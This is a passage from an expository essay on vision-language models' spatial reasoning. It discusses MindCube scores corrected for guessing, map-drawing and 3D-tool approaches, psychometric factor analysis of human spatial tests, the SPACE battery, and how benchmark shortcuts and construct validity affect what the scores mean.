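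MindCube doesn't test the theory's prediction that people find a problem harder when several layouts fit. Each question has one correct option, and the researchers discarded Among scenes if three or more photographs hid objects that the other photographs couldn't help locate. The benchmark therefore can't show whether a model builds a preferred layout first or overlooks the alternatives.

MindCube could also test the theory's claim that a single mental model can't contradict itself. Each Among scene has about 25 questions, so researchers could check whether an AI model's answers all fit one layout, as Knauff and colleagues did with people. The published scores count each question separately.

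Wang and colleagues tested consistency between pairs of questions. They changed the central object's appearance or added more central objects, kept the surroundings the same, and asked the same question again. The model SpaceQwen answered only one of the two questions correctly in about 40% of pairs. A model that guessed each time, with a one-in-three chance of being right, would do this in 44% of pairs (2 × 1/3 × 2/3), so the result shows little more than that SpaceQwen was close to guessing.

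### The 2025 scores, corrected for guessing

MindCube's questions have different numbers of options, so the chance level varies. It is 36.36% for Rotation, 30.66% for Around, 32.29% for Among and 32.35% for the full set. A simple correction makes scores with different chance levels easier to compare:

corrected score = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance)

The corrected score is 0% for guessing and 100% for answering every question correctly. GPT-5 scored 93.33% on Rotation, so its corrected score is (0.9333 − 0.3636) / (1 − 0.3636), or about 90%. The table gives the accuracies that Wang and colleagues reported for four models, with the corrected scores in brackets.

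| Model | Rotation | Around | Among |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 93.33% (90%) | 41.63% (16%) | 34.17% (3%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.50% (77%) | 38.40% (11%) | 25.95% (−9%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 48.42% (19%) | 47.62% (24%) | 44.21% (18%) |
| DeepSeek-VL2-Small | 37.00% (1%) | 26.91% (−5%) | 50.38% (27%) |

GPT-5 was nearly perfect when the camera turned on the spot but barely better than guessing when the camera moved around an object. A general ability to combine views into one layout should have helped with both. Its Rotation score may reflect the kind of arithmetic used to solve the staircase question, although similar counting would also solve the question about the stool.

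The overall scores are harder to compare because they are based on different samples. DeepSeek-VL2-Small scored highest at 47.62%, just ahead of GPT-5 at 47.59%. DeepSeek's overall score matches the average of its category scores when they are weighted by the full set's mix of categories. GPT-5's category scores average 37.9% with those weights but 47.2% with the weights of the smaller MindCube-Tiny sample, so its overall score almost certainly comes from Tiny. GPT-5 would lead by about five points if both models' scores were weighted by the Tiny mix, while DeepSeek would lead by nearly ten with the full mix.

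Gemini's overall score of 47.05% corresponds to 494 correct answers out of 1,050, which also suggests that it was tested on MindCube-Tiny. But its category scores average only 40.3% with the Tiny weights and 30.1% with the full weights. If its other category scores are right, Gemini would have needed 227 of the 600 Among questions, or 37.8%, to reach 494. The published Among score of 25.95% is therefore probably a mistake or from a different run, and Gemini may have scored slightly above chance in that category, rather than below it.

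DeepSeek's high overall score came mostly from questions whose text describes a turn and then a movement, such as whether turning right and moving forward brings you closer to a window. It answered 87.13% of these correctly, but only 32.97% of questions in which the camera had moved and turned between photographs. Another model, InternVL2-8B, scored 7.36% on the first type. Scores so far above and below chance suggest that models favoured either "yes" or "no" on these questions.

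LLaVA-OneVision's results count against this explanation. It also did well on these questions, with 84.38%, but its overall accuracy fell from 47.08% to 34.17% when short captions replaced the photographs. A simple bias toward one answer should have produced similar accuracy with the captions, unless they changed the bias too.

For the human baseline, reported in the paper's appendix, five people each answered every question in MindCube-Tiny. They scored between 94.20% and 94.77%, averaging 94.55%. That average covers about 92% of the gap between chance and a perfect score, and is far higher than the score of any model Wang and colleagues tested.

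### Giving a small model a map

Wang and colleagues then tested whether a cognitive map would help Qwen2.5-VL-3B, a vision-language model with three billion parameters. Their maps are written as text. A "plain" map gives each object's position on a 10 × 10 grid, and an "augmented" map adds the position and direction of each camera.

One map has a white jar at (5, 5), a floral bed sheet at (5, 8), a headboard at (2, 5), a clothes rack at (5, 2) and a table with cups at (8, 5). The second number increases from top to bottom. The camera for image 4 is at (6, 5) and points left. The question is what is to the left of the jar from that viewpoint. Someone facing the left edge of the map has the bottom edge on their left, so the answer is the bed sheet, which is below the jar on the map.

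To judge a map that the model has drawn, the researchers compare it with the true one:

1. For each pair of objects, they find whether one is left of, right of, above or below the other on the map. If the objects are diagonal from each other, the larger of the horizontal and vertical distances decides.
2. They turn the model's map to see whether any orientation fits the true map.
3. The map counts as isomorphic if, in one of these orientations, it contains every object and every pair has the correct relation.

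The isomorphic rate is the percentage of the model's maps that pass. The test is strict in that one misplaced object is enough to fail, but a map can pass by chance. For example, if a model correctly arranges the objects in an Among scene as a cross but places the four outer ones at random, its map has a one-in-six chance of passing, because four of the 24 possible arrangements are the true map in different orientations. A map with only two objects will nearly always pass, since turning it can put them in the right order.

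The table shows the main results on MindCube-Tiny. All the maps that the model drew are plain ones.

| Training | What the model did | Accuracy | Isomorphic rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Answered directly | 37.81% | |
| None | Received a correct map, then answered | 32.00% | |
| None | Received a correct map, then reasoned in words | 41.43% | |
| None | Drew a map, then reasoned | 41.33% | 7.43% |
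| 10,000 examples | Answered directly | 52.67% | |
| 10,000 examples | Reasoned in words | 55.43% | |
| 10,000 examples | Drew a map, then answered | 54.29% | 45.52% |
| 10,000 examples | Drew a map, then reasoned | 57.81% | 35.33% |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Reasoned in words | 59.14% | |
| Examples, then reinforcement learning | Drew a map, then reasoned | 61.33% | 35.33% |

During reinforcement learning, the model answered questions and received a large reward for a correct answer and a small one for using the correct format.

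Before training, giving the model a correct map lowered its accuracy to about chance. Even when it could reason in words about the map, its accuracy was only 13% of the way from chance to a perfect score. The model evidently had trouble using a layout as well as building one, so its low score from photographs alone doesn't show that it had no layout. Adding intermediate views between the photographs didn't help either.

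Wang and colleagues conclude that models do best when they draw a map and then reason about it. This method had the highest score, gaining 20 points from training on examples, but training on questions and answers alone gained 15. Adding a map to reasoning in words raised the score by 2.4 points, or about 25 of 1,050 questions. The advantage was similar after reinforcement learning.

Some of the benefit may also have depended on clues in the text. Many questions label the photographs as showing the front, left, back and right of the scene. When the researchers removed these labels, the best score for drawing a map and reasoning was 54.0%, compared with 52.8% for answering directly. The advantage fell from 5.1 points to 1.2, or about 13 questions.

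Training also helped unevenly. After reinforcement learning, the version that drew maps had improved from 36.00% to 69.17% on Among but fallen from 34.00% to 29.50% on Rotation. If the model had learned a general way to combine views, its Rotation score should have improved too.

In another experiment, training only the vision encoder left accuracy at 37.81%, while training only the language model raised it to 51.43%. The researchers infer that the difficulty lies in reasoning about the views, since the pretrained encoder may already supply enough visual information. The language model might also have learned rules that fit MindCube's question templates.

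### Better maps without better answers

The model that drew a map and answered immediately produced more correct maps than the one that also reasoned, but fewer correct answers. Reinforcement learning then raised the reasoning model's accuracy by 3.5 points without changing its isomorphic rate. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues used reinforcement learning on a model that drew augmented maps, without first training it on examples. It scored 52.48%, although none of its maps were correct. A version trained on examples to draw augmented maps also scored 52.48%, with 13.90% of its maps correct.

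The question about the jar shows that a model can draw a correct map and still give the wrong answer. Four versions of the model had learned from examples to draw maps. In their published answers, all four placed every object correctly, but only one gave the right answer, "bed sheet". The version that drew a plain map and then reasoned put the clothes rack opposite the bed sheet on its map. Its reasoning contradicted that map by describing the views as if the table were opposite the bed sheet, and it answered "table".

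A correct map also doesn't prove that the model worked out the layout from the photographs. In the main experiments, the training maps listed the objects in random order. With a fixed order, the model that drew a map and answered immediately had an isomorphic rate of 89.05%, up from 45.52%. Its accuracy rose only from 54.29% to 54.38%, a gain of one correct answer.

The way the researchers made the true maps probably explains this jump. A program generated them from templates, and in an Among scene it always put the central object at (5, 5) and the others at (5, 8), (2, 5), (5, 2) and (8, 5). The published prompt for the jar question lists the objects in the same order as these positions. A model could therefore produce the correct map by copying the names into the template, without using the photographs. Wang and colleagues also warn that models can exploit a fixed order, and they use the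 random-order results as their main ones.

When the model also reasoned, it answered more accurately with the fixed order than without it. For plain maps, accuracy was 60.76% rather than 57.81% after training on examples, and 70.67% rather than 61.33% after reinforcement learning. The fixed order also came with higher accuracy for augmented maps at both stages. It may have made the maps more useful, or it may also have given the model clues about the answers.

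### Later scores without 3D tools

General-purpose models have improved considerably since 2025. *Spatial-TTT* (March 2026) reported 63.9% for Gemini 3 Pro on MindCube-Tiny. The latest scores come from *SpatialMind* (November 2026). Corrected scores are again in brackets.

| Model | Overall | Rotation | Around | Among |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 71.63% (58%) | 92.00% (87%) | 79.20% (70%) | 61.53% (43%) |
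| GPT-5.6 Luna | 56.44% (35%) | 80.00% (69%) | 72.40% (60%) | 41.69% (14%) |

The Among setting is still the hardest, but Gemini 3.5 Flash now scores well above chance on it. Stronger models were already available by November, so these scores may understate what general-purpose models can do. The research group Epoch AI, which tracks MindCube's public leaderboard, also describes leading models as performing far below people.

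Small differences in scores between papers mean little, because the same model can score quite differently on the same 1,050 questions. *Geometrically-Constrained Agent for Spatial Reasoning* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2025) reports 35.8% for GPT-4o, while *From Views to Worlds* (Tian, Fan and colleagues, 2026) reports 42.3%. *Active Exploring like a Pigeon* (2026) lists 38.81% for GPT-4o on MindCube-Tiny, but Wang and colleagues obtained that score on the full set.

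Training on MindCube's own questions can raise scores far more than training on other spatial tasks. Tian and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on MindCube's training set, which raised its accuracy from 34.5% to 74.8% without any 3D tools. In *Render to Reason* (2026), training a four-billion-parameter model on other spatial data raised its accuracy only from 37.6% to 39.8%. Adding features from a network that reconstructs 3D scenes lowered the score to 37.1%, and training the model to predict the view from other positions as well raised it to 41.9%. The models and methods differ, but the size of the gap suggests that much of what a model learns from MindCube's training set is specific to that kind of question.

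### Reconstructing the scene in 3D

Other researchers give vision-language models software that builds a 3D scene from the photographs. A reconstruction program estimates the distance to whatever appears at each pixel, along with the position and direction of each camera. It can then place each pixel in space:

point = R(d · K⁻¹u) + t

Here u is the pixel's position in the photograph and d is its estimated depth. K describes the lens and converts the pixel into a direction from the camera. R and t rotate and shift the result according to the camera's direction and position. Another program outlines the objects in the photographs, so the system can tell which points belong to the stool and which to the sofa.

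The table shows accuracy on MindCube-Tiny with and without such tools.

| System | Without 3D tools | With 3D tools |
|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, no extra training | 47.3% | 64.2% |
| Kamali and colleagues, no extra training | 38.86% | 78.06% |
| Tian and colleagues, no extra training | 34.5% | 43.8% |
| Tian and colleagues, trained on MindCube | 74.8% | 90.8% |

*SATURN* (Kamali, Premsri and colleagues, 2026) leaves most of the spatial reasoning to a program. To decide whether one object is to the left of another, the program subtracts the second object's position from the first's and converts the difference into the viewer's directions. In the question about the jar, the bed sheet is three squares below the jar on the map. "Down" on the map is "left" for the camera in image 4, so the bed sheet is three squares to the left of the jar from that view.

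The system turns this distance into a score between 0 and 1, which allows for uncertainty in the reconstruction:

score = σ((distance − m) / τ)

The function σ is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1. The constant m sets how far to the left an object must be for a score of 0.5, and τ sets how sharply the score changes around that point. A language model writes a short Python program that combines these scores to answer the question.

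Kamali and colleagues also gave the estimated scene to Qwen3-VL-8B as text and had the model reason from it directly. Its accuracy rose from 38.86% to 60.86%, so it could make good use of a layout, unlike the smaller Qwen2.5-VL-3B. The Python program added another 17 points. The researchers traced 46.6% of the full system's mistakes to choosing or locating the relevant objects and only 6.8% to writing the program.

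Chen and colleagues have the vision-language model first state whose viewpoint the question concerns and what it needs to measure. The model then uses reconstruction, object detection and Python to find the answer. The tools raised accuracy on Among from 35.0% to 59.8% but lowered it on Rotation from 87.0% to 82.0%. One likely reason for the drop is that reconstruction software can't use information in the question's text. In one failure on another benchmark, the software put the cameras in the wrong order even though the text specified that the camera had turned 60° between photographs.

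SATURN uses such statements to correct the camera directions, which raised accuracy on Rotation by 3.5 to 9 points, depending on the reconstruction program. It still averaged 85.67%, below the 89.50% that Gemini 2.5 Pro achieved without tools. The wording of a Rotation question apparently gives a model much of the information it needs.

Tian and colleagues let the model explore the reconstructed scene. It can turn, move forward or back, and zoom, and the software returns the new view after each action. It can also query which objects are visible or how two camera positions are related, and the software returns the answer in words. For the stool question, for example, it could turn right from the viewpoint of image 1 and look for the office area. It must answer after at most four rounds of exploration.

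Without training, small models often stopped exploring too early, repeated useless actions or looked in irrelevant places. Tian and colleagues therefore trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on successful examples from a much larger model, then used reinforcement learning to reward correct answers and useful actions. The trained model reached 90.8%, within four points of the human score. Of the 56 points it gained, 40 came from training without the 3D scene and 16 from access to the scene.

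Tools don't guarantee a high score. *Spatial Harness* (November 2026) gives models a reconstructed scene that they can examine with a physics engine. Four models using it scored from 55.33% to 72.67% accuracy, and the best was only about a point above Gemini 3.5 Flash without tools.

### Whose model of the scene is it?

A reconstructed 3D scene is iconic in Johnson-Laird's sense, because its parts are arranged like the parts of the room. A system that uses one can work out relations that no photograph shows. By this description, the whole system has a spatial model, and a robot builder may not care which component contains it.

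A person can answer questions from a floor plan without having formed a mental model of the building. Similarly, in Kamali and colleagues' system, reconstruction software builds the layout, a Python program draws the conclusion, and the vision-language model mainly identifies objects. The system's score is good evidence that these components work together, but it provides little evidence about what the vision-language model represents.

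The maps drawn by Wang and colleagues' model can more reasonably be called the model's own, since the network produced them itself. They resemble the notes of the children who drew pieces of clothing in order while they reasoned. Tian and colleagues' network is an intermediate case. It selects where to look and produces the conclusion, but other software builds the scene, much as image tools rotated the letters for o3 in the letter-rotation test.

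On MindCube, people scored 94.55% using only the photographs, while the 90.8% score was achieved with 3D tools, so the two scores don't measure the same ability. The 74.8% that Tian and colleagues report without tools is a closer comparison, but it comes from a separately trained network. We can't tell from it whether the network that learned to explore the 3D scene could still work out the layout without it.

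## Test batteries and the structure of spatial ability

Psychologists usually treat mental rotation, perspective-taking and navigation as different abilities, and AI researchers have largely adopted this division along with the tests. To check whether two tests measure different abilities, psychologists give both to many people and measure how strongly the scores correlate. Spatial abilities tested this way turn out to be distinguishable but closely related.

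Researchers have also given batteries of spatial tests to vision-language models. The results can't yet show whether the models' spatial abilities are related to one another in the same way as people's, partly because many of the models did no better than guessing.

### From correlations to factors

A correlation across people measures whether those who do well on one test also do well on another. It is 1 if the scores rise together in a straight line and 0 if there is no such trend. A low correlation doesn't prove that two tests measure different abilities, because luck and the peculiarities of each test also lower it. Benedict Fehringer's *R-Cube-SR Test* (2023) cites correlations of only 0.34 to 0.62 between tests that are meant to measure the same spatial factor.

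Factor analysis tries to separate the ability from the peculiarities. It assumes that a score depends on a hidden factor, such as skill at mental rotation, plus whatever is specific to the test. A test's loading is its correlation with the factor. If two tests have loadings a and b, the expected correlation r between them is:

same factor: r = a × b

different factors: r = a × b × φ

Here φ is the correlation between the two factors. If φ is 1, the factors can't be told apart.

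Bar-Hen-Schweiger and Henik (2024), in *Looking beyond seeing*, gave seven spatial tests to 133 students in Israel. Two of the tests involved rotating objects. In one, students compared cube figures, and in the other, the Purdue test, they applied a rotation shown on one object to another object. Two more tests involved taking a different viewpoint. Students either gave the direction of an object from an imagined position or chose the picture that showed a scene as seen from a red pillar. The correlations were:

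| | Direction test | Pillar test |
|---|---|---|
| Cube figures | 0.17 | 0.31 |
| Purdue test | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The two rotation tests correlated at 0.41, and the two viewpoint tests at 0.30. If both tests in a pair load equally on their factor, the loading is √0.41, or 0.64, for rotation and √0.30, or 0.55, for viewpoint. A rotation test and a viewpoint test should then correlate at 0.64 × 0.55 × φ, or 0.35φ, where φ is the correlation between the two factors. The four correlations in the table average 0.30, so φ is about 0.30 / 0.35, or 0.86. The two factors are therefore nearly the same, even though the tests look only loosely related.

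This estimate is rough. With 133 people, a measured correlation of 0.30 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about 0.14 to 0.45.

In their full analysis, Bar-Hen-Schweiger and Henik used all seven tests and added a third factor, which they measured with imagined paper folding and clock hands. They checked whether merging factors made the model fit the data significantly worse. Merging rotation with perspective-taking raised the misfit by 2.52 points, from 7.73 to 10.25, which is less than the 3.84 points needed for significance. Merging either of them with the third factor made the fit significantly worse.

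### Turning an object or moving oneself

*A dissociation between mental rotation and perspective-taking spatial abilities* (Hegarty and Waller, 2004) provides the best-known evidence for separating the two abilities. The study used a revised version of a test that Maria Kozhevnikov and Mary Hegarty developed in 2001. People see a picture of several objects and imagine standing at one, such as a flower, and facing another, such as a tree. They then give the direction of a third, such as a cat. The test's instructions, in *Perspective Taking/Spatial Orientation Test* (Hegarty, Kozhevnikov and Waller, 2022), forbid people to turn the booklet because that would make the task easier.

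In their first experiment, Hegarty and Waller found that rotation and perspective-taking were separable however they tested people. In the second, they extended the result to large imagined environments. But the two abilities were still closely related. Bar-Hen-Schweiger and Henik give the correlation between the factors as 0.81, so they share about two-thirds of their variance (0.81² = 0.66).

The Israeli result is only weak evidence against the separation. A larger sample might have shown a significant difference, and one of the three tests of perspective-taking had a reliability of 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1. Another required participants to work out the cross-section of a solid cut by a plane, a task that other researchers count as a test of visualization. Most of Kozhevnikov's participants said they had imagined themselves in the scene, but some had mentally rotated the objects instead,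 so the same test may also measure different abilities in different people.

Other studies suggest that mental rotation and perspective-taking are separate abilities. In *Measuring Spatial Abilities in Children*, Frick and Pichelmann (2023) found that four mental rotation tests reflected a single factor in 96 children aged six to nine, while a perspective-taking test was only weakly related to it. In *Mental rotation, perspective taking, and performance profiling*, Negen (2025) examined how performance changes with the angle. The graph was a straight line for rotation but had a notch for perspective-taking, and Negen concluded that the two depend on fundamentally different processes. However, Surtees and colleagues had found a straight line for perspective-taking, so the notch may depend on the task.

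Negen's conclusion is compatible with a high correlation across people, just as fast runners tend to be good at the long jump even though running and jumping are different movements.

### Small objects and large environments

Psychologists also distinguish small-scale ability, which concerns objects and shapes, from large-scale ability, which concerns environments that people move through. They disagree on where perspective-taking belongs. *Shared and Distinct Neural Bases of Large- and Small-Scale Spatial Ability*, a review of brain-imaging studies, counts it as large-scale, but some test batteries list it as small-scale.

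In *Evidence for a unitary structure of spatial cognition beyond general intelligence*, Malanchini, Rimfeld and colleagues (2020) tested the distinction with 2,660 British twins aged 19 to 22. The twins solved a mystery in a virtual town by reading maps, following directions and remembering routes. Most also took ten tests with objects and shapes, with the two batteries at least five months apart.

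A single factor didn't fit the 16 tests well. Two factors, one for each battery, fitted much better, but the batteries differed in format as well as content. When the researchers sorted the tests by content instead, two factors no longer fitted. They settled on three factors (object manipulation, navigation and visualization), which correlated with one another at 0.73 to 0.95. The perspective-taking tests from both batteries belonged to the visualization factor, despite their different formats.

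A general spatial factor accounted for 69% of the differences in object manipulation and 79% of those in navigation. Malanchini's group therefore calls spatial ability largely unitary. General intelligence accounted for only 55% of the genetic variation in that factor, so spatial ability isn't just general intelligence.

Navigation itself may be less uniform than this suggests. Lader, Nguyen and Newcombe (2025), in *Individual differences in navigation skill*, had 94 adults learn two virtual environments and one real one. In each, participants pointed to places they couldn't always see and built a map from memory. Their scores were partly related across all three environments, but otherwise grouped by environment rather than by task. Rotation and perspective-taking tests also predicted performance differently from one environment to another. Even for people, therefore, a score from one virtual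 environment is an incomplete measure of navigation ability.

### SPACE, a battery for neural networks

In October 2024, Ramakrishnan, Wijmans and colleagues at Apple adapted 15 tests from this literature for neural networks. They called the battery SPACE and concluded, in *Does Spatial Cognition Emerge in Frontier Models?*, that spatial cognition had not yet emerged in these models.

Ten of the tests are small-scale. They include mental rotation, perspective-taking, fitting pieces into a square, and remembering the order in which blocks light up. For the five large-scale tests, a model first sees a walk through one of ten environments. It then has to judge directions and distances between landmarks, choose the correct map, retrace the route, or find a shortcut that the walk didn't show.

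All but one of the tests also have a text version, in which rows of characters replace the pictures. The table shows scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the strongest models at the time. Guessing would give 25% on each of these tests.

| Test | Images: model | Images: people | Text: model | Text: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directions to landmarks | 29.0% | 82.8% | 29.2% | 66.7% |
| Choosing the correct map | 27.5% | 96.6% | 51.7% | 66.7% |
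| Mental rotation | 29.9% | 78.5% | 37.5% | 90.0% |
| Perspective-taking | 21.8% | 80.0% | 50.0% | 75.0% |
| Order of the blocks | 56.5% | 100.0% | 97.5% | 100.0% |
| Finding targets in a grid | 90.5% | 95.0% | 97.0% | 96.0% |

The text version of mental rotation is easier because the shapes are flat. The two versions of perspective-taking are more alike, but the models did much better with text. GPT-4v scored 67.5% with text and 28.0% with images, so trouble with the geometry alone can't explain its low score with images. Claude was near chance in both versions of the task that tests directions to landmarks.

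Models had to retrace routes and find shortcuts one step at a time. Scores depend on reaching the goal and on the length of the path, so a model that reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary gets 50%. On shortcuts, GPT-4o scored 6.4% when it saw the environment from the ground and 25.9% when it saw a small map of its immediate surroundings. Random moves scored 0%. The paper gives no human scores for either test.

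Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that the models fall short of the spatial intelligence of animals, but the paper's results tables contain no animal scores. The shortcut test goes back to Tolman's work with rats, and many species can find their way around familiar places. However, a rat that has walked through a maze has had a very different experience from a model that has seen a series of pictures. The small-scale tests can't support the comparison at all, since researchers have used them only with people.

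### Nine human tests and thirteen models

In *Defining and Evaluating Visual Language Models' Basic Spatial Abilities*, Xu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) gave 13 models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, nine existing psychological tests with little adaptation. The tests covered five abilities: spatial perception, spatial relations, spatial orientation, mental rotation and visualization. The models averaged 24.95 out of 100. People had averaged 68.38 in earlier studies, with between 51 and 1,480 participants per test.

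The researchers report that the models resembled people in doing best at orientation and worst at mental rotation. But the tests have different chance levels, which the comparison doesn't take into account:

| Test | Task | Guessing | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Road map | Say whether each turn on a route is left or right | 50% | 48.6% | 84.7% |
| Net cube | Match a cube to its unfolded form (three options) | 33.3% | 31.4% | 55.0% |
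| Stacked cubes | Match views of a building made of cubes (five options) | 20% | 18.2% | 58.5% |
| Purdue rotations | Apply a rotation to a new object (five options) | 20% | 18.0% | 63.6% |
| Cube figures | Find the two rotated copies among four figures | 16.7% | 16.4% | 45.0% |

On average, the models did no better than guessing on any of these tests. They scored highest on orientation because the only orientation test has two possible answers, so a program that guessed would also score highest there.

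The road-map average in the table covers ten models. Xu and colleagues discarded scores when a model gave the same answer throughout, which left three models without a score on this test. Their published average of 37.4% matches the data only if those three count as zero.

Some individual scores were higher but could be unstable. Qwen2-VL-72B scored 47.8% on the cross-section test, but 23.3% when the researchers presented the answer choices separately. Five worked examples raised accuracy on the same test by 26 points. The researchers blame the models' architecture for the remaining errors, but such a large gain suggests that unfamiliarity with the task also lowered the original scores.

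### Do abilities go together across models?

Xu's group found correlations below 0.4 between every pair of the five abilities across the 13 models, and concluded that the abilities are independent. That conclusion doesn't follow, because if most scores are close to chance, the differences between models are largely luck, and luck on one test is unrelated to luck on another. The correlations would then be low whether or not the abilities were related.

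The threshold is also too easy to meet. In the Israeli data, the cube figures and the direction test correlated at only 0.17, although their underlying factors were closely related.

Thirteen models are in any case too few to estimate a correlation precisely. With 13 independent models, a measured correlation of 0.4 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.8. Even if researchers measured a correlation of exactly zero, they would need about 25 independent models to rule out a true value of 0.4, and nearly 100 to rule out 0.2.

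The 13 models weren't independent either. They came from five makers, and models from the same maker usually share much of their training data and design. One of the InternVL2 models also uses Llama 3, another maker's language model. Malanchini's group had a similar problem because twins resemble each other more than strangers do, so they used only one twin from each pair to study how the tests were related. If models from the same maker were near copies, Xu's sample would amount to about five independent models, and a correlation of 0.85 among five could easily be due to chance.

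Shared training can distort the correlations in either direction. If one developer trains all its models on many folding puzzles but few maps, they will do well on folding tests and badly on map tests, and the two abilities will look less related than they are. If another developer has more data and computing power, its models may do better on every test, making the abilities look more related than they are.

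SPACE's scores seem to show the second effect. Across the ten language models that took the text version, mental rotation scores correlate at 0.96 with scores on adding two grids of dots and at 0.82 with scores on a memory game about hidden treasure. In the Israeli study, the correlations between single tests were all below 0.5. But the ten models ranged from GPT-4o to Llama 3 8B, which scored 14.4% on mental rotation, well below chance, and may have had trouble with the instructions. The 0.96 correlation could simply reflect that some models were better at following instructions and reasoning in general.

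To find out whether models have a distinct spatial ability, researchers would have to include nonspatial tests, as Malanchini's group did when they separated spatial ability from general intelligence. Researchers would also need many unrelated models that score above chance.

### Results since SPACE

The SPACE scores are for models from 2024. Models were then poor at estimating measurements, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues made the wrong answers on their distance test easy to exclude. By August 2025, GPT-5 had reached human level on measurement and spatial relations, according to *Holistic Evaluation of Multimodal LLMs on Spatial Intelligence* (2025). That evaluation standardized the prompts and scoring across eight benchmarks, so its comparisons between models are more reliable than comparisons across separate papers. GPT-5 outperformed the other models but still failed some basic spatial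 tasks that the paper describes as effortless for a child.

The evidence on models released in 2026 comes from separate benchmarks with different human baselines. The models succeed most clearly at taking into account what a person across a table can see. In October 2026, GPT-6 Astra almost never chose a block that the other person couldn't see, a mistake adults sometimes make in similar tasks.

Models still lag behind people at combining several photographs into one layout. In November, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored more than 20 points below people on MindCube. Models also seemed weak at mental rotation in July, when the best model on *Spatial-IQ* got fewer than half of the quarter turns right. SPACE's navigation scores are too old to show whether current models could retrace a route or find a shortcut.

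## What a human test measures when a neural network takes it

Psychologists use Shepard and Metzler's cube figures to measure skill at mental rotation, although the test records only whether people answer "same" or "different". They can infer this skill from the answers because they know a lot about how people solve such problems. Much of that knowledge doesn't apply to neural networks, so the same score can mean something different for a network.

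A network can pass a test without having the ability the test is meant to measure, or fail despite having it. Researchers have ways of detecting both, but they still disagree about whether a network that solves the problems differently from people has the same ability, and whether human tests are worth giving to networks.

### What makes a test valid for people

A test has construct validity to the degree that differences in its scores come from differences in the ability it is meant to measure, which psychologists call a construct. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, by Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues, expresses the link with a simple equation for the score on one item:

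score = α + λ × ability + ε

The constant α is higher for easier items. The loading λ is how much the score rises with each unit of ability, and ε covers everything else, such as luck. Psychologists estimate these values from many people's answers, then use them to interpret the scores of other people from the same population.

Before using a test with a different group, researchers should check it for measurement invariance, which means that two test-takers with the same ability have the same chance of getting each score, whichever group they belong to. The rotating-figure task probably fails this check for some vision-language models. People find left-right questions hardest when the figure faces the opposite way from them, but o4-mini did better on those questions than on ones at intermediate angles. If the questions measured the same ability in people and the model, their order of difficulty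 would likely be similar for both.

Psychologists who give spatial tests to adults also assume, usually without having to say so, that the adults can see the items and understand the task. Prunty and colleagues had to check this for vision-language models, and found that the models often misjudged which way a figure was facing. Another assumption is that people haven't memorised the items, but a network may have encountered published figures in training.

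People all have bodies with a front, a back and two sides, and they have spent years handling objects and walking around them. Their posture affects how easily they take another person's viewpoint, which can't be true of a language model. Psychologists also assume that people solve the test items in much the same way, but this isn't always true even of people, since some solve perspective-taking problems by mentally turning the objects.

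### False passes

The usual way to find questions that don't require the picture is to remove it, as the researchers did for *KilometerVision*. Brown, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"*, argue that this isn't enough, because a model that can't yet answer without the picture may learn to. They tested this with Qwen2-7B, a language model that takes only text:

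1. They divided a benchmark's questions at random into five parts.
2. They trained the model on the text and correct answers of four parts, then tested it on the fifth.
3. They repeated this until each part had served as the test.

The model never saw a picture. The table compares its scores out of 100 before and after this training.

| Benchmark | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench (videos of rooms), all questions | 24.7 | 42.7 |
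| VSI-Bench, multiple choice only | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| CV-Bench (includes questions about depth) | 47.3 | 60.3 |
| MMStar (questions chosen because they need the picture) | 24.2 | 29.5 |
| MMMU (questions that require specialist knowledge) | 34.2 | 33.6 |

Before training, the model did about equally badly on MMStar and on VSI-Bench's multiple-choice questions, so removing the pictures alone would not have revealed that VSI-Bench has many more patterns to learn than MMStar. The answer to more than half of VSI-Bench's counting questions is 2. In CV-Bench questions about which of two objects is closer, books are the right answer in 60 of the 64 that mention them, while a bookcase is the right answer in none of the 42 that mention one.

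Models don't normally train on a benchmark's own answers, so these scores exaggerate the problem. But similar questions can teach the same patterns. Brown and colleagues used VSI-Bench's templates to write 10,000 questions about other rooms and trained a video model on them. Its score rose from 36.7 to 57.1 with the videos and from 25.9 to 44.7 without them, so most of the 20-point gain may not have depended on the videos.

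The researchers then removed 54% of VSI-Bench's questions because answer patterns made them easy to guess. The trained model's score without videos fell from 44.7 to 32.0, while its score with videos fell less, from 57.1 to 48.7. However, the new version doesn't cover the same material, since it lost 86% of the medium-difficulty questions about relative direction but only 2% of the easy ones.

The same check would be useful for MindCube. Training on similar questions greatly raised accuracy there, and a fixed order of objects probably let a model fill in maps without using the photographs. But testing a model on text alone can't detect shortcuts in the pictures themselves, such as judging height from silhouettes.

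A model can also pass because its developers designed it for the test or because its training data included the test. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) points out that developers can study a published intelligence test, work out the general form of the problems and write a program to solve them. Evans did much the same in the 1960s with a program called ANALOGY. A model can now be exposed to a test without anyone intending it, because published items can enter the training data with other text and pictures from the web. Memorisation can't have helped much on the many spatial tests where models scored near chance, but it becomes a more plausible explanation as scores rise.

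Other false passes come from rules that work only at certain angles, like the left-right swap behind the M-shaped curve in the rotating-figure task. *Decoupling the components of geometric understanding in Vision Language Models* (2025) reports a similar result for Gemini with geometric figures. Gemini did nearly as well as people at 90°, worse at other angles, and very badly when the examples had random orientations. People's performance did not differ significantly with orientation. On a test with only quarter turns, Gemini would have scored nearly as well as people.

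### False failures

A network can also fail a test for reasons unrelated to the ability being tested. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, call these obstacles auxiliary factors. They think researchers are quick to doubt a language model's successes but rarely apply the same caution to its failures.

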